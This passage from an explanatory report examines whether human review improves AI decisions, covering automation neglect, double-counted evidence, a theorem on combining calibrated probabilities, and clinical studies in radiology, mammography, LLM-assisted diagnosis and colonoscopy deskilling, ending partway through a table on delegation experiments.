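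Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in general, underweighting alone cannot make AI advice harmful. The underweighted evidence moves the doctor's belief in the right direction and never too far, so if it changes her decision, the new decision is the one that all the evidence supports. The proof assumes that she weighs her own information correctly, and it compares her performance with the AI only to her performance without it. She can still do much worse than the AI would alone. The people detecting lies lost much of the model's accuracy by underweighting its advice.

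Automation bias causes the opposite problem, in which a reviewer lets errors through. If she accepts everything, *c* and *f* are both zero, and the hospital pays for a check that changes nothing. Accepting too much can also do harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites research in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer, and warns that the problem is worst in high-volume work.

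A milder form appears in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), which looked at 122 questions on which an AI was unsure of its answer. Showing people the AI's two likeliest answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when its first choice was right. When its first choice was wrong, and a human check should be most useful, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

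Telling reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, corrects only one kind of mistake. Berger and colleagues separate people's general readiness to take advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. In one dataset on fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people alone only 51%, so people would have done better by taking more of its advice. On book reviews, people alone were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. There, people already took advice about as readily as they should, and to improve substantially they would have had to get much better at recognizing which advice was wrong.

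### Counting the same evidence twice

Agarwal and colleagues also describe signal dependence neglect, which means treating one's own judgment and the AI's as separate evidence when both rest on the same information. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a tumor, and a shadow on an X-ray raises it to 80%. The doctor and the AI each estimate 80% from that same shadow.

Each estimate corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. If the doctor treats the two as independent, she multiplies them and gets 16 to 1, or 94%. But both estimates are based on the same shadow, so the right answer is still 80%. Among 100 such patients she expects about 6 to be healthy, when in fact 20 are. If she operates whenever she is at least 90% sure, she will operate on all 100, whereas without the AI's agreement she would have ordered another test.

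Multiplying would be correct if the evidence were separate. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical disease that affects one person in 1,000. The doctor and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who do not. Of 100,000 people, either one alone flags 70 who are ill and 999 who are healthy, so a single flag means only a 6.5% chance of disease. If their errors are independent, both flag 49 of the ill and about 10 of the healthy, and the chance rises to 83%. If they always flag the same people because they rely on the same sign, it stays at 6.5%. A doctor who sees two flags but does not know how far the evidence overlaps cannot tell whether treating immediately is right or badly wrong.

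A doctor who ignores the overlap may even change her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose the AI usually gives 90% for shadows like the one she puts at 80%, but this time it gives 60%. Alone, 60% is mild evidence of a tumor, so if she forgets the overlap, she raises her estimate to 86%. But the unusually low figure suggests that something else in the image counts against a tumor, so she should have lowered her estimate. Giving the AI half weight would reduce the error, but her estimate would still rise to 83%.

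The reassuring result about underweighting therefore no longer holds once a doctor ignores dependence. Agarwal and colleagues prove that she will be worse off with the AI than without it for some combinations of evidence, whatever weights she uses. A perfectly rational doctor could not be worse off on average, because she would ignore any output that added no new information. The radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment showed both automation neglect and signal dependence neglect.

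Amin and colleagues work out how the damage changes as the AI improves. In their model, the truth about a case is spread over many small clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the doctor already has. She has to estimate a number, such as how long a patient will take to recover. She knows how accurate she and the AI each are, but she forgets the overlap. If *h* is the amount of information she has and *m* the amount the AI has, her average squared error is

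1/*T* + 2λ*m*/*T*², where *T* = 1 + *h* + *m*

on a scale where always guessing the average scores 1. The first term is the error she would have if none of the clues overlapped, and the second is the penalty because some do. Her error alone is 1/(1 + *h*), and the AI's is 1/(1 + *m*). With *h* = 1 and an overlap of 70%, the errors are as follows.

| AI's information, compared with the doctor's | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor with AI | Doctor with AI who allows for the overlap |
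|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.500 | 0.769 | 0.514 | 0.492 |
| 100% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 | 0.459 |
| 140% | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.464 | 0.416 |

The weak AI makes the doctor slightly worse. She and an AI as good as she is do better together than either does alone, but a stronger AI would do better without her. If the overlap were less than half, even a weak AI would help her, while above 75% the two together would never do better than both the doctor alone and the AI alone. At any overlap, the AI alone eventually does better than the two together if it keeps improving and she doesn't get better at using it.

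Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as AI improves, as long as new models draw on the same pool of sources, because each model adds familiar and unfamiliar clues in about the same proportion. A new kind of sensor could change this. They recommend training AI to predict what people miss, and they leave measuring the overlap in real work to future research.

### Why no fixed rule is safe

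A hospital might try to remove these biases by having the doctor and the AI each give a calibrated probability, then using a formula, rather than the doctor, to combine the two into a decision. But *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that, for some data, even a rational person can never decide optimally from an AI's calibrated confidence in its answers.

Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2025) prove a broader result in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. They require only that a rule never be less accurate than the *worse* of the two parties, and essentially the only rules that meet even this standard always follow the same party.

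A population of 700 patients shows how a sensible rule can fail.

| Group | Patients | Ill | Human's probability | AI's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 90% | 40% |
| B | 100 | 40 | 40% | 90% |
| C | 500 | 500 | 90% | 90% |

The human and the AI are both calibrated. The human gives every patient in groups A and C a 90% probability of being ill, and 540 of those 600 patients are ill. The human gives every patient in group B a 40% probability, and 40 of those 100 are ill. The AI gives 90% to groups B and C and 40% to group A, and the same proportions are ill. If each calls a patient ill when the probability is above 50%, the human is right about 40 patients in A, 60 in B and all 500 in C, which is 600 of the 700 patients. The AI is also right about 600.

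Averaging the two probabilities gives 65% for everyone in A and B. The hospital then calls all of them ill and is right about only 40 in each group, for a total of 580. Using the more confident of the two estimates also gives 580, because 90% is further from 50% than 40% is.

The human's 90% is correct for groups A and C taken together, but only 40% of the patients in A are ill. Calibration means that 90% of all the patients she rates at 90% are ill, but it doesn't determine what share are ill among the ones the AI rates at 40%. A rule for settling disagreements depends on that share.

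Calling every disputed patient healthy would work here, with 620 patients right, but it would fail in a second hospital with 325 patients. Suppose that for 100 of them, the human gives a 90% chance of illness and the AI gives 40%. For another 100, the human gives 40% and the AI gives 90%. In each of these groups, 90 patients are ill. Both give 40% to the remaining 125, who are all healthy. Both are again calibrated, and each is right about 225 patients, but calling the disputed patients healthy is right about only 145.

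A rule that uses only the two probabilities cannot distinguish the hospitals, so it must settle each kind of dispute the same way in both. Calling all disputed patients ill fails in the first hospital, and calling them all healthy fails in the second. The rule must therefore always side with the human or always side with the AI.

The general proof is similar. If a rule does not always follow the human, it disagrees with her for some pair of probabilities. Peng and colleagues use that pair to construct a population in which the rule is less accurate than the human and no more accurate than the AI. They construct another in which it is less accurate than the AI and no more accurate than the human. When the two populations are merged, the rule is less accurate than both the human and the AI. Among the 700 patients, averaging is less accurate than the AI in group A and less accurate than the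 human in group B, while group C keeps both the human and the AI calibrated.

The theorem applies to yes-or-no questions, calibrated probabilities and deterministic rules, and it counts all errors equally. It shows that any rule that mixes the two parties' judgments fails in some population. Such a rule may still succeed in many others, and the proof doesn't show how common the failures are.

Whether averaging hurts also depends on the measure. If the hospital wanted probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, the squared error of the average could never be larger than that of the worse party. For the 700 patients, averaging reduces the mean squared error from 0.111 to 0.094 but leads to 20 more wrong decisions. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens under other measures and with more than two possible answers.

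### Certainty, independence and joint records

The theorem has an exception for certainty. If a calibrated doctor gives some patients a probability of illness of exactly 100%, all of them are ill, whatever the AI's output. One party can therefore make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. Peng and colleagues mention tennis, where officials sometimes leave line calls to a machine.

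A reviewer who overrides only when she is certain, and is always right when she does, has an *f* of zero. If she catches at least some errors, she satisfies the override condition at any level of AI accuracy below 100%. Someone who overrides a formula only for exceptions as clear as Meehl's broken leg comes close to this. The theorem's exception requires certainty, and being 95% sure is not enough. People who feel certain are sometimes wrong, so a hospital would have to check how often its doctors' "obvious" corrections were right.

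Combining judgments is also safe when their errors are independent. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right about 90% of the time. The eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet proved a general version of this for juries. But a doctor and an AI that look at the same X-ray are unlikely to err independently.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who knows that an AI's predictions have at least some minimum connection to the truth, but not exactly how good the AI is. If her errors and the AI's are unrelated or tend to go in opposite directions, using its predictions cautiously is sure to help her on average. If the errors tend to go in the same direction, she can be sure of a gain only if the AI is good enough, or her own judgment poor enough, to compensate. When Byun and Wilder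 compared people's forecasts with those of language models, the errors did tend to go in the same direction. Instructing the models to focus on what others might have missed weakened this tendency but did not reliably remove it.

*Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) finds a related problem in a standard formula for combining a human's answer with a model's probabilities. The formula assumes that, once the truth is known, the model's output gives no further information about the human's answer. When the human and the model use the same information, this assumption becomes less accurate as the model approaches the best possible one, and the combined probabilities become less well calibrated, even without any human misjudgment.

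The remaining option is to collect data on how the two parties err together. In the first hospital, a record of 200 past disputes would show that about 40% of the patients were ill, give or take 7 percentage points. That is enough to justify calling disputed patients healthy, which gets 620 right instead of 600. The second hospital's records would support calling them ill. A hospital could also use these records to estimate *c* and *f* and check whether its reviewers meet the override condition.

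Such records can also support delegation, in which a rule fixed in advance sends each case to either the AI or a human. Nalisnick and colleagues show that the rule must identify which cases each handles better, and that this becomes harder as the human's expertise grows. When the human relies on information the system lacks, such as how a patient looks when walking into the room, the rule may never be able to identify all the cases the human should decide.

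## What happens when clinicians review an AI's reading or diagnosis?

Medicine is a convenient field for testing whether experts make these errors, because researchers can show clinicians the records of past patients, add or withhold an AI's output, and compare their answers with those of leading specialists. Most of these experiments compare assisted clinicians with unassisted ones. Fewer also score the AI alone.

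### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal and colleagues tested their theory of automation neglect on 227 professional radiologists. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for American hospitals, and 33 for a Vietnamese hospital group. The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford's health system.

Every radiologist saw the chest X-rays. Depending on the patient, they also saw an AI's predictions, the clinical history, both, or neither. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and lab results, which can clarify an ambiguous image. For instance, a cloudy area in a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

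The AI was CheXpert, a neural network trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and published in 2019. It gives a probability for each condition and does not use the clinical history. Before they started, the radiologists read about its accuracy and looked at 50 examples of its output.

The researchers divided the participants among three versions of the experiment. In the largest, 159 radiologists saw each patient's case only once, so they could not remember an earlier answer. In the second, 33 radiologists in Vietnam read the same 60 cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between repeats. In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then read them again with it. The last two versions show how the same radiologist's assessment of the same patient changes between conditions.

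To score the answers, the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to read all 324 cases with the histories. They counted a condition as present if the specialists' average probability for it was above 50%. "Accurate" here therefore means "in agreement with the five specialists", who may sometimes be wrong. Many chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, doctors tend to order it only for patients they already suspect have the condition, so the selective-labels problem arises again. The main results held under several other standards, including one that left out cases on which the specialists were unsure.

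The main analysis covers two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs and abnormalities of the heart and central chest. The AI had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own judgment would have reached 0.88, so the two together could have done better than either alone.

When the radiologists saw the AI's predictions, their own estimates moved 18% closer to the AI's, but their average error did not change significantly. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%. Some of that gain may have arisen because the five specialists whose readings set the standard had seen the same histories.

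Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The participants did about as well as the radiologists who originally read these X-rays at Stanford, and randomly offering some participants a cash bonus for accuracy made no significant difference.

### When the predictions helped and when they harmed

The average effect was roughly zero because gains and losses canceled out. Radiologists improved when the AI confidently ruled out a condition and got worse when its prediction fell in the middle of the range. The predictions also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own answer and worsened the performance of those who had confidently ruled the condition out.

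The researchers proved that automation neglect alone could not have caused this harm. In the best-fitting statistical model, the radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own information a weight of 0.88, where 1 is the correct weight for each. With those weights, an AI prediction that should raise an estimate from 20% to 69% raises it to only about 34%.

The radiologists also ignored the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. For each reading, the researchers estimated how much the prediction should have changed the radiologist's assessment, given what she already knew, and how much it would have changed if she had ignored the overlap. They then measured how her error changed when she saw the prediction.

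| Where the prediction would move someone who ignored the overlap | Share of readings | Measured change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| In the right direction, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
| In the right direction, but too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| In the wrong direction | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

Weighted by their shares of the readings, these changes add up to an increase of about 0.2 points, because a large gain on a quarter of the readings outweighed small losses on the rest.

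Most of the radiologists would have come closer to the specialists' standard by adopting the AI's predictions unchanged. When the AI confidently ruled out a condition, its prediction helped the radiologists, but the AI alone still did better than they did with its help. When the AI was uncertain, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best when they had not seen its prediction.

### Which cases to delegate

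These results suggest that a hospital could delegate cases by looking at the AI's prediction first. It could then leave the case to the AI, give it to a radiologist with the prediction, or give it to a radiologist without the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest choice for each prediction, counting $10 for a radiologist's time and nothing for the AI's. The participants' recommendations implied that a false alarm was about half as bad as a missed condition. The dollar cost of a missed condition was unknown, so the researchers tried a wide range of figures.

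For cloudy areas in the lungs, the best policy leaves almost every case to the AI if a miss costs less than $100. If a miss is extremely costly, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The policy with the fewest costly errors also saves $4.90 per patient compared with having an unassisted radiologist read everything.

The policy hides predictions only because radiologists handle uncertain ones badly. A hospital with perfectly rational radiologists would show them the prediction in every case it did not leave to the AI. Training that corrected the mistake would therefore remove the reason for hiding predictions.

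The calculation considers one condition at a time, but a patient whose lungs the AI has cleared may still need a radiologist to look for a broken rib, and then the hospital saves nothing. Radiologists might also change their habits once they realized they were getting only cases that were difficult for the AI.

The model's age is a more serious limitation. A current system would probably be more accurate than one from 2019, and it could read the clinical notes as well as the X-ray, which would reduce the radiologists' advantage. Greater accuracy would also make the override condition harder to meet. But radiologists might give more weight to a system with a better reputation, and the experiment can't show whether they would use it more wisely. The participants also never learned which of their answers were right, so they had little chance to improve.

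### Who benefits

If a hospital could tell in advance which radiologists the AI would help, it could offer the predictions only to them. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) looked for ways to predict who would benefit among 140 participants in the same experiment, using 15 chest conditions instead of two.

The AI's effect on a radiologist's average error ranged from an increase of 1.3 points to a decrease of 1.4, on a scale of 100. Unaided radiologists had average errors of between 6 and 14 points, so the effect was large enough to change a radiologist's rank among her colleagues. Years of experience did not predict who gained, and neither did specializing in chest imaging or having used AI tools before.

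The radiologists' unaided accuracy didn't predict how much AI helped them either. Yu and colleagues measured unaided skill on one set of patients and the AI's effect on another, because using the same patients for both can make AI seem to help weak readers most. If a radiologist has bad luck with 30 patients when she reads them without AI, she will probably do better on them the second time, even if the AI contributes nothing. When the researchers used the same patients for both measurements, they found a strong but spurious link, in which each extra point of unaided error appeared to add about a third of a point of benefit.

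The AI's errors mattered much more. When its prediction was within 20 points of the specialists' average, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, their error rose by 17 points, though this happened in only 371 of more than 176,000 readings. Predictions that were too high were more harmful than predictions that were too low by the same amount. An overestimate of 20 to 40 points raised radiologists' error by about 3 points, while an underestimate of the same size lowered it by nearly as much. Yu and colleagues warn against inferring a psychological cause from this pattern, because the AI's errors are correlated with other features of a case, such as how likely the patient was to have the condition.

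### Wrong suggestions in mammography

Large errors are too rare in ordinary use to study easily, so some researchers create them. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

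The last column of the table combines the two kinds of case in the same proportion as the experiment, which had 28 correct suggestions and 12 wrong ones.

| | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |
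| Suggestions alone | 100% | 0% | 70% |

To improve on an AI that is 70% accurate, a reviewer must correct its errors at more than 2.3 times the rate at which they make its correct answers wrong. The very experienced radiologists narrowly exceeded this threshold, with a ratio of about 2.6. The inexperienced ones rejected a fifth of the correct suggestions and gave the right rating for only a fifth of the mammograms with a wrong one. Their ratio was therefore about 1, no better than if they had chosen which suggestions to change at random.

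The study cannot show how much of this the suggestions caused because, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the radiologists without the AI. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may also have been harder to rate.

A later pilot study from the University of Nottingham did compare readers with and without AI. Ten readers judged 60 cases on their own and, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking recorded slightly fewer and shorter fixations on these images, so the readers seem to have searched less carefully when the AI marked nothing.

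False alarms had no such effect. On healthy breasts where the AI had marked something, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The marks came with scores, and a low score may have reassured readers about an area that had worried them. In one example, six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area without the AI, but only two did so after it gave the suspicious areas scores of 35% or less. The AI was wrong about 28 of the 60 cases, a far higher share than in real screening, so the study shows how its errors affect readers but not how often those errors would harm patients.

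### Studies in which assistance helped

Other studies report large gains. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the largest. Thirteen American doctors read 750 still images from fetal ultrasound scans, and 250 of the images showed one of eight abnormalities, such as an undersized heart chamber. The doctors read every image once with an AI tool and once without it, at least four weeks apart.

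| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.689 | 0.909 |
| Sensitivity | 54.2% | 88.5% |
| Specificity | 80.7% | 87.9% |
| Time per image | 40 seconds | 23 seconds |

Every doctor's sensitivity rose, by between 18 and 66 percentage points. This is augmentation on a scale that the chest X-ray experiment never approached.

Several features of the study probably enlarged the gain. Some of the doctors did not spend most of their working day reading fetal scans, and all of them had to judge single images instead of moving ones. The researchers also did not tell them which abnormalities the tool covered. Without AI, a doctor had to think of what might be wrong, while the tool listed the relevant abnormalities and gave a result for each. Some of the researchers worked for Sonio, the company that makes the tool.

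The study did not test the AI alone, so it does not directly show how the doctors' review affected the AI's performance. The assisted AUC of 0.909 would be an improvement if the AI alone scored 0.87, but a decline if it scored 0.95.

As a rough estimate, other figures in the paper suggest that the doctors' review barely changed the AI's accuracy. The AI disagreed with the reference standard in 12% of cases, so it was right in about 88%. Doctors using the AI detected 88.5% of the 250 abnormal images and correctly cleared 87.9% of the 500 normal ones, which also comes to about 88%. The doctors corrected roughly a quarter of the AI's errors, or about 30 in every 1,000 images. If both accuracy figures count the same images, the doctors must also have introduced about 30 new errors per 1,000.

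In a Singapore study that did include an AI-alone arm, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, Goh, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 17 radiologists to read the mammograms of 500 women, half of whom had cancer. With AI, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 78.9% among junior trainees and from 76.1% to 80.4% among senior trainees. Among fully qualified consultants, it rose from 82.3% to 83.9%, which could be due to chance.

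The AI alone had an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.90 for consultants working without it, a difference that could be due to chance. With the AI's help, junior trainees reached 0.86 and senior trainees 0.88, increases of 0.02 or 0.03 that were not statistically significant. This brought the trainees closer to consultants, but they were still less accurate than the AI alone.

Few studies compare AI alone with clinicians who use AI. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (Diaz-Perdomo, Losada-Peña et al., 2026), a systematic review, included 21 studies. Eleven compared AI alone with human readers, six compared AI-assisted readers with unassisted ones, and only four did both. Assistance improved readers' performance fairly consistently, especially among the less experienced. The review also cites a meta-analysis of cancer imaging in which AI raised readers'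 sensitivity from 67% to 79% and their specificity from 82% to 87%, though there were concerns about bias in half of the studies behind those figures.

Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports AI only as a supervised tool. Caution may well be sensible, since 18 of the 21 studies used past cases and none measured patient outcomes. But most of the studies did not compare supervised AI with AI alone, so they cannot show that supervision makes readings more accurate.

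The gain from AI assistance also depends on the kind of image. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a 2026 meta-analysis of three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement from AI for either junior or senior radiologists. Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), in *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, found consistent gains for hip and limb fractures, but more false alarms for wrists and ribs. AI was weakest on the spine, where it missed more fractures than experienced radiologists.

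Their review reports the largest gains among trainees, emergency doctors and other non-specialists. Yu found that experience did not matter, but all of Yu's participants were radiologists, and an emergency doctor who rarely reads X-rays has much more to gain from a second opinion. Another 2026 meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, found that junior clinicians with AI still did worse than senior clinicians with AI once the researchers allowed for the type of scan.

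### Diagnosis with language models

A radiologist and an image model both estimate the chance of a condition from an image. A language model can instead discuss a whole case, suggest possible diagnoses and give the evidence for and against each. This extra detail gives a doctor more to check, but it can also make the model's answer more persuasive.

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial, which took place in late 2023. Fifty American doctors had an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in the model's training data.

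For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, chose the most likely one, and named up to three next steps. Graders scored every part without knowing which group an answer came from. The researchers also gave each case to GPT-4 themselves three times, using a carefully prepared prompt.

| | Median score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with usual sources | 74% |
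| Doctors with usual sources and GPT-4 | 76% |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% |

After statistical adjustment, access to GPT-4 raised doctors' scores by 2 percentage points, which could easily be chance (95% confidence interval: −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors with their usual sources (2 to 30). All 22 surviving transcripts from the group given GPT-4 show that the doctors used it.

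The gap between 76% and 92% overstates how much the doctors' judgment worsened the results. The researchers had refined their prompt over several attempts, while the doctors got no training in how to use the model, and more than half of them had previously used such models less than once a month. Goh and colleagues suggest that better prompts might explain part of the model's lead. The scoring also rewarded complete written answers, which a language model produces easily but a doctor with ten minutes per case may not. The comparison with GPT-4 alone has a wide confidence interval because it rests on three runs through six cases.

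GPT-4 is now several generations old, so the trial is mainly of historical interest. More recent results vary. In the ALLIANCE trial of 2026, Kremer, Knitza and colleagues gave 82 doctors at seven hospitals difficult cases in rheumatology, which covers joint and immune diseases. One group could consult Prof. Valmed, a language model that RheumNow describes as cleared by European regulators for medical diagnosis, and the other could use conventional search tools. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the share of correct first-choice diagnoses rose from 22.2% to 33.3% after the first group consulted the AI, and from 23.3% to 35.0% after the second group used conventional search.

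ACDIS's *AI tool quicker, not more accurate than humans when diagnosing rheum disease* reports that doctors using the AI were right 33.3% of the time, the same as the model working alone, so on this measure the doctors neither improved nor lowered its performance. The AI gave them no advantage over a search engine except speed. They spent 94 seconds on a case with the AI and 206 seconds without it. The researchers also saw signs of overconfidence and excessive reliance on the AI.

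An earlier trial with an overlapping research team had a different result. Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Enhance Diagnostic Reasoning of Medical Students in Rheumatology*, found that students with a language model were more accurate than both students with conventional resources and the model alone. This is complementarity, and the students achieved it with far less training than the doctors in the ALLIANCE trial. They spent 505 seconds per case, compared with 287 for the control group. The students may have used the model to think cases through, and the doctors to get quick answers, but neither trial tested this explanation.

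Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues (2025) pooled 15 studies involving 498 doctors and found that language models improved diagnostic accuracy slightly on average (Hedges' *g* = 0.20). The effect was 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27) in an updated version covering 42 studies up to June 2026, which Yesil Science summarizes in *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026).

The 2023 trial's planners expected scores to have a standard deviation of about 16 points, so a *g* of 0.22 would be worth between 3 and 4 points on its scale. The benefit barely changed as the number of studies nearly tripled, although developers released much stronger models meanwhile. This fits the idea that the way doctors use a model limits the gain more than the model's ability does, but many of the newer studies may still have tested older models. The meta-analysis did not compare the assisted doctors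 with the models alone, and most of the studies were preprints or used simulated cases.

### Where clinicians still add something

In the chest X-ray study, radiologists did better than the AI on cases where the AI was uncertain, and they became more accurate when they had the patient's history, which the AI could not use. Experienced radiologists also find spinal fractures that AI misses.

In trials with written cases, clinicians had done much of the work before the AI started. The cases in the 2023 trial included the patient's history, physical examination findings and lab results, so someone had already decided what to ask, what to examine and which tests to order. GPT-4's score of 92% shows that it could reason well from facts a doctor had collected, but the trial did not test how well it could collect them.

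Choosing a treatment requires weighing risks and preferences as well as finding the right answer. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 practicing doctors decided how to manage five cases, with GPT-4 or with conventional resources only. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone.

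Unlike in the diagnosis trial, the doctors gained from the model without giving up its advantage. But the result doesn't show complementarity. Assisted doctors scored an estimated one point or so lower than GPT-4 alone, and the confidence interval, from 9 points lower to 7 points higher, is too wide to rule out a real benefit or a real loss from their involvement. The scores also came from a rubric that experts had written for imaginary encounters. A doctor can earn points on such a rubric for mentioning that a frail patient might refuse surgery, but it can't measure whether she would have found out what the patient wanted.

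### Whether unaided skill declines

All of these studies measure clinicians' unaided skill at one point in time, as if it were fixed. If clinicians lose skill by relying on AI, they will catch fewer of its errors and do worse whenever it is unavailable.

The first prominent evidence came from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and AI tools mark suspected ones on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centers that introduced such a tool at the end of 2021, after which doctors used it for only some examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without AI in the three months after.

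| | Patients | Patients with at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience does not explain the fall. The researchers suggest that doctors who grow used to the AI's marks become less attentive without them.

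Other explanations remain possible, because the study was observational and had no comparison group of centers that never adopted AI. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been more hurried. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. The last row of the table shows that even with AI, doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had without it a few months earlier. If the tool helps at all, something besides lost skill probably lowered the detection rate in the second period.

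Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. The study does not show whether the doctors would have recovered it after a period without AI.

A real decline would also distort the usual measure of AI's contribution, which compares examinations with and without AI in the same period. In the second period, the detection rate was 2.9 points higher with AI than without it, but 3.1 points lower than the doctors' unaided rate before the tool arrived.

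## Which ways of dividing the work let humans improve results?

A person can improve on an AI only by contributing something it lacks. She may have information the AI does not, such as a patient's mention of a lump, or she may be right more often on some kinds of case. Peng and colleagues cite work showing that complementarity is possible exactly when each party has an advantage on some subset of cases. Someone must also be able to identify those cases. Campagner and colleagues cite a proof that a rule based only on the overall accuracy of the human and the AI generally cannot achieve complementarity.

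Suppose a hospital has 800 routine cases and 200 unusual ones.

| | Cases | Doctor right | AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 800 | 736 | 784 |
| Unusual | 200 | 150 | 120 |
| Total | 1,000 | 886 | 904 |

If the hospital gives the routine cases to the AI and the unusual ones to the doctor, 934 decisions are right, 30 more than with the AI alone. If it cannot tell which cases are unusual and gives the doctor 200 at random, it can expect about 900 right decisions, slightly fewer than with the AI alone, because this makes little use of the doctor's skill with unusual cases.

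### Delegating the cases where the AI is unsure

The simplest way to sort cases is by the AI's confidence. If a calibrated model gives a statement a 55% chance of being true, accepting such statements will be right only 55% of the time, and a person may well do better.

Health Imaging's *Collective super intelligence* describes an early test in which 13 radiologists looked for pneumonia on 50 chest X-rays. A system that consulted the radiologists when the algorithm's diagnosis might be uncertain did better than individual radiologists or algorithms alone. But the radiologists worked on those cases as a group, so pooling their opinions may explain part of the gain.

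Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied delegation in more detail by paying 1,501 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw GPT-4o's calibrated probability that each statement was true and could search the web, while GPT-4o had no internet access. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had always accepted GPT-4o's answer, but the difference varied between cases.

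| AI's probability that a statement is true | AI alone right | People who see the probability right |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when it gave a probability between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range, where the AI was more confident. The researchers therefore predicted that the best results would come from leaving the confident cases to the AI and giving people the rest.

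The method behind this prediction may be more useful than the prediction itself, because a hospital cannot test every arrangement. The method assumes that a person's accuracy depends only on the probability she is told, so one experiment can measure her accuracy at each probability. To predict how a new arrangement will perform, the designer multiplies the share of cases at each probability by the accuracy of whoever decides them, then adds the products.

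The same measurements show how much detail to give people about the AI's probabilities. Suppose the AI gives half the statements a probability of 24% and the other half 81%. People who see these figures are right about 76% of the time, compared with about 63% if they see only the average, 52.5%.

The researchers then tested five arrangements on about 2,000 new participants.

| Who decides | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
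|---|---|---|
| People, without AI | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| People, told one of three levels of probability | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People, told the exact probability | 73.5% | 72.3% |
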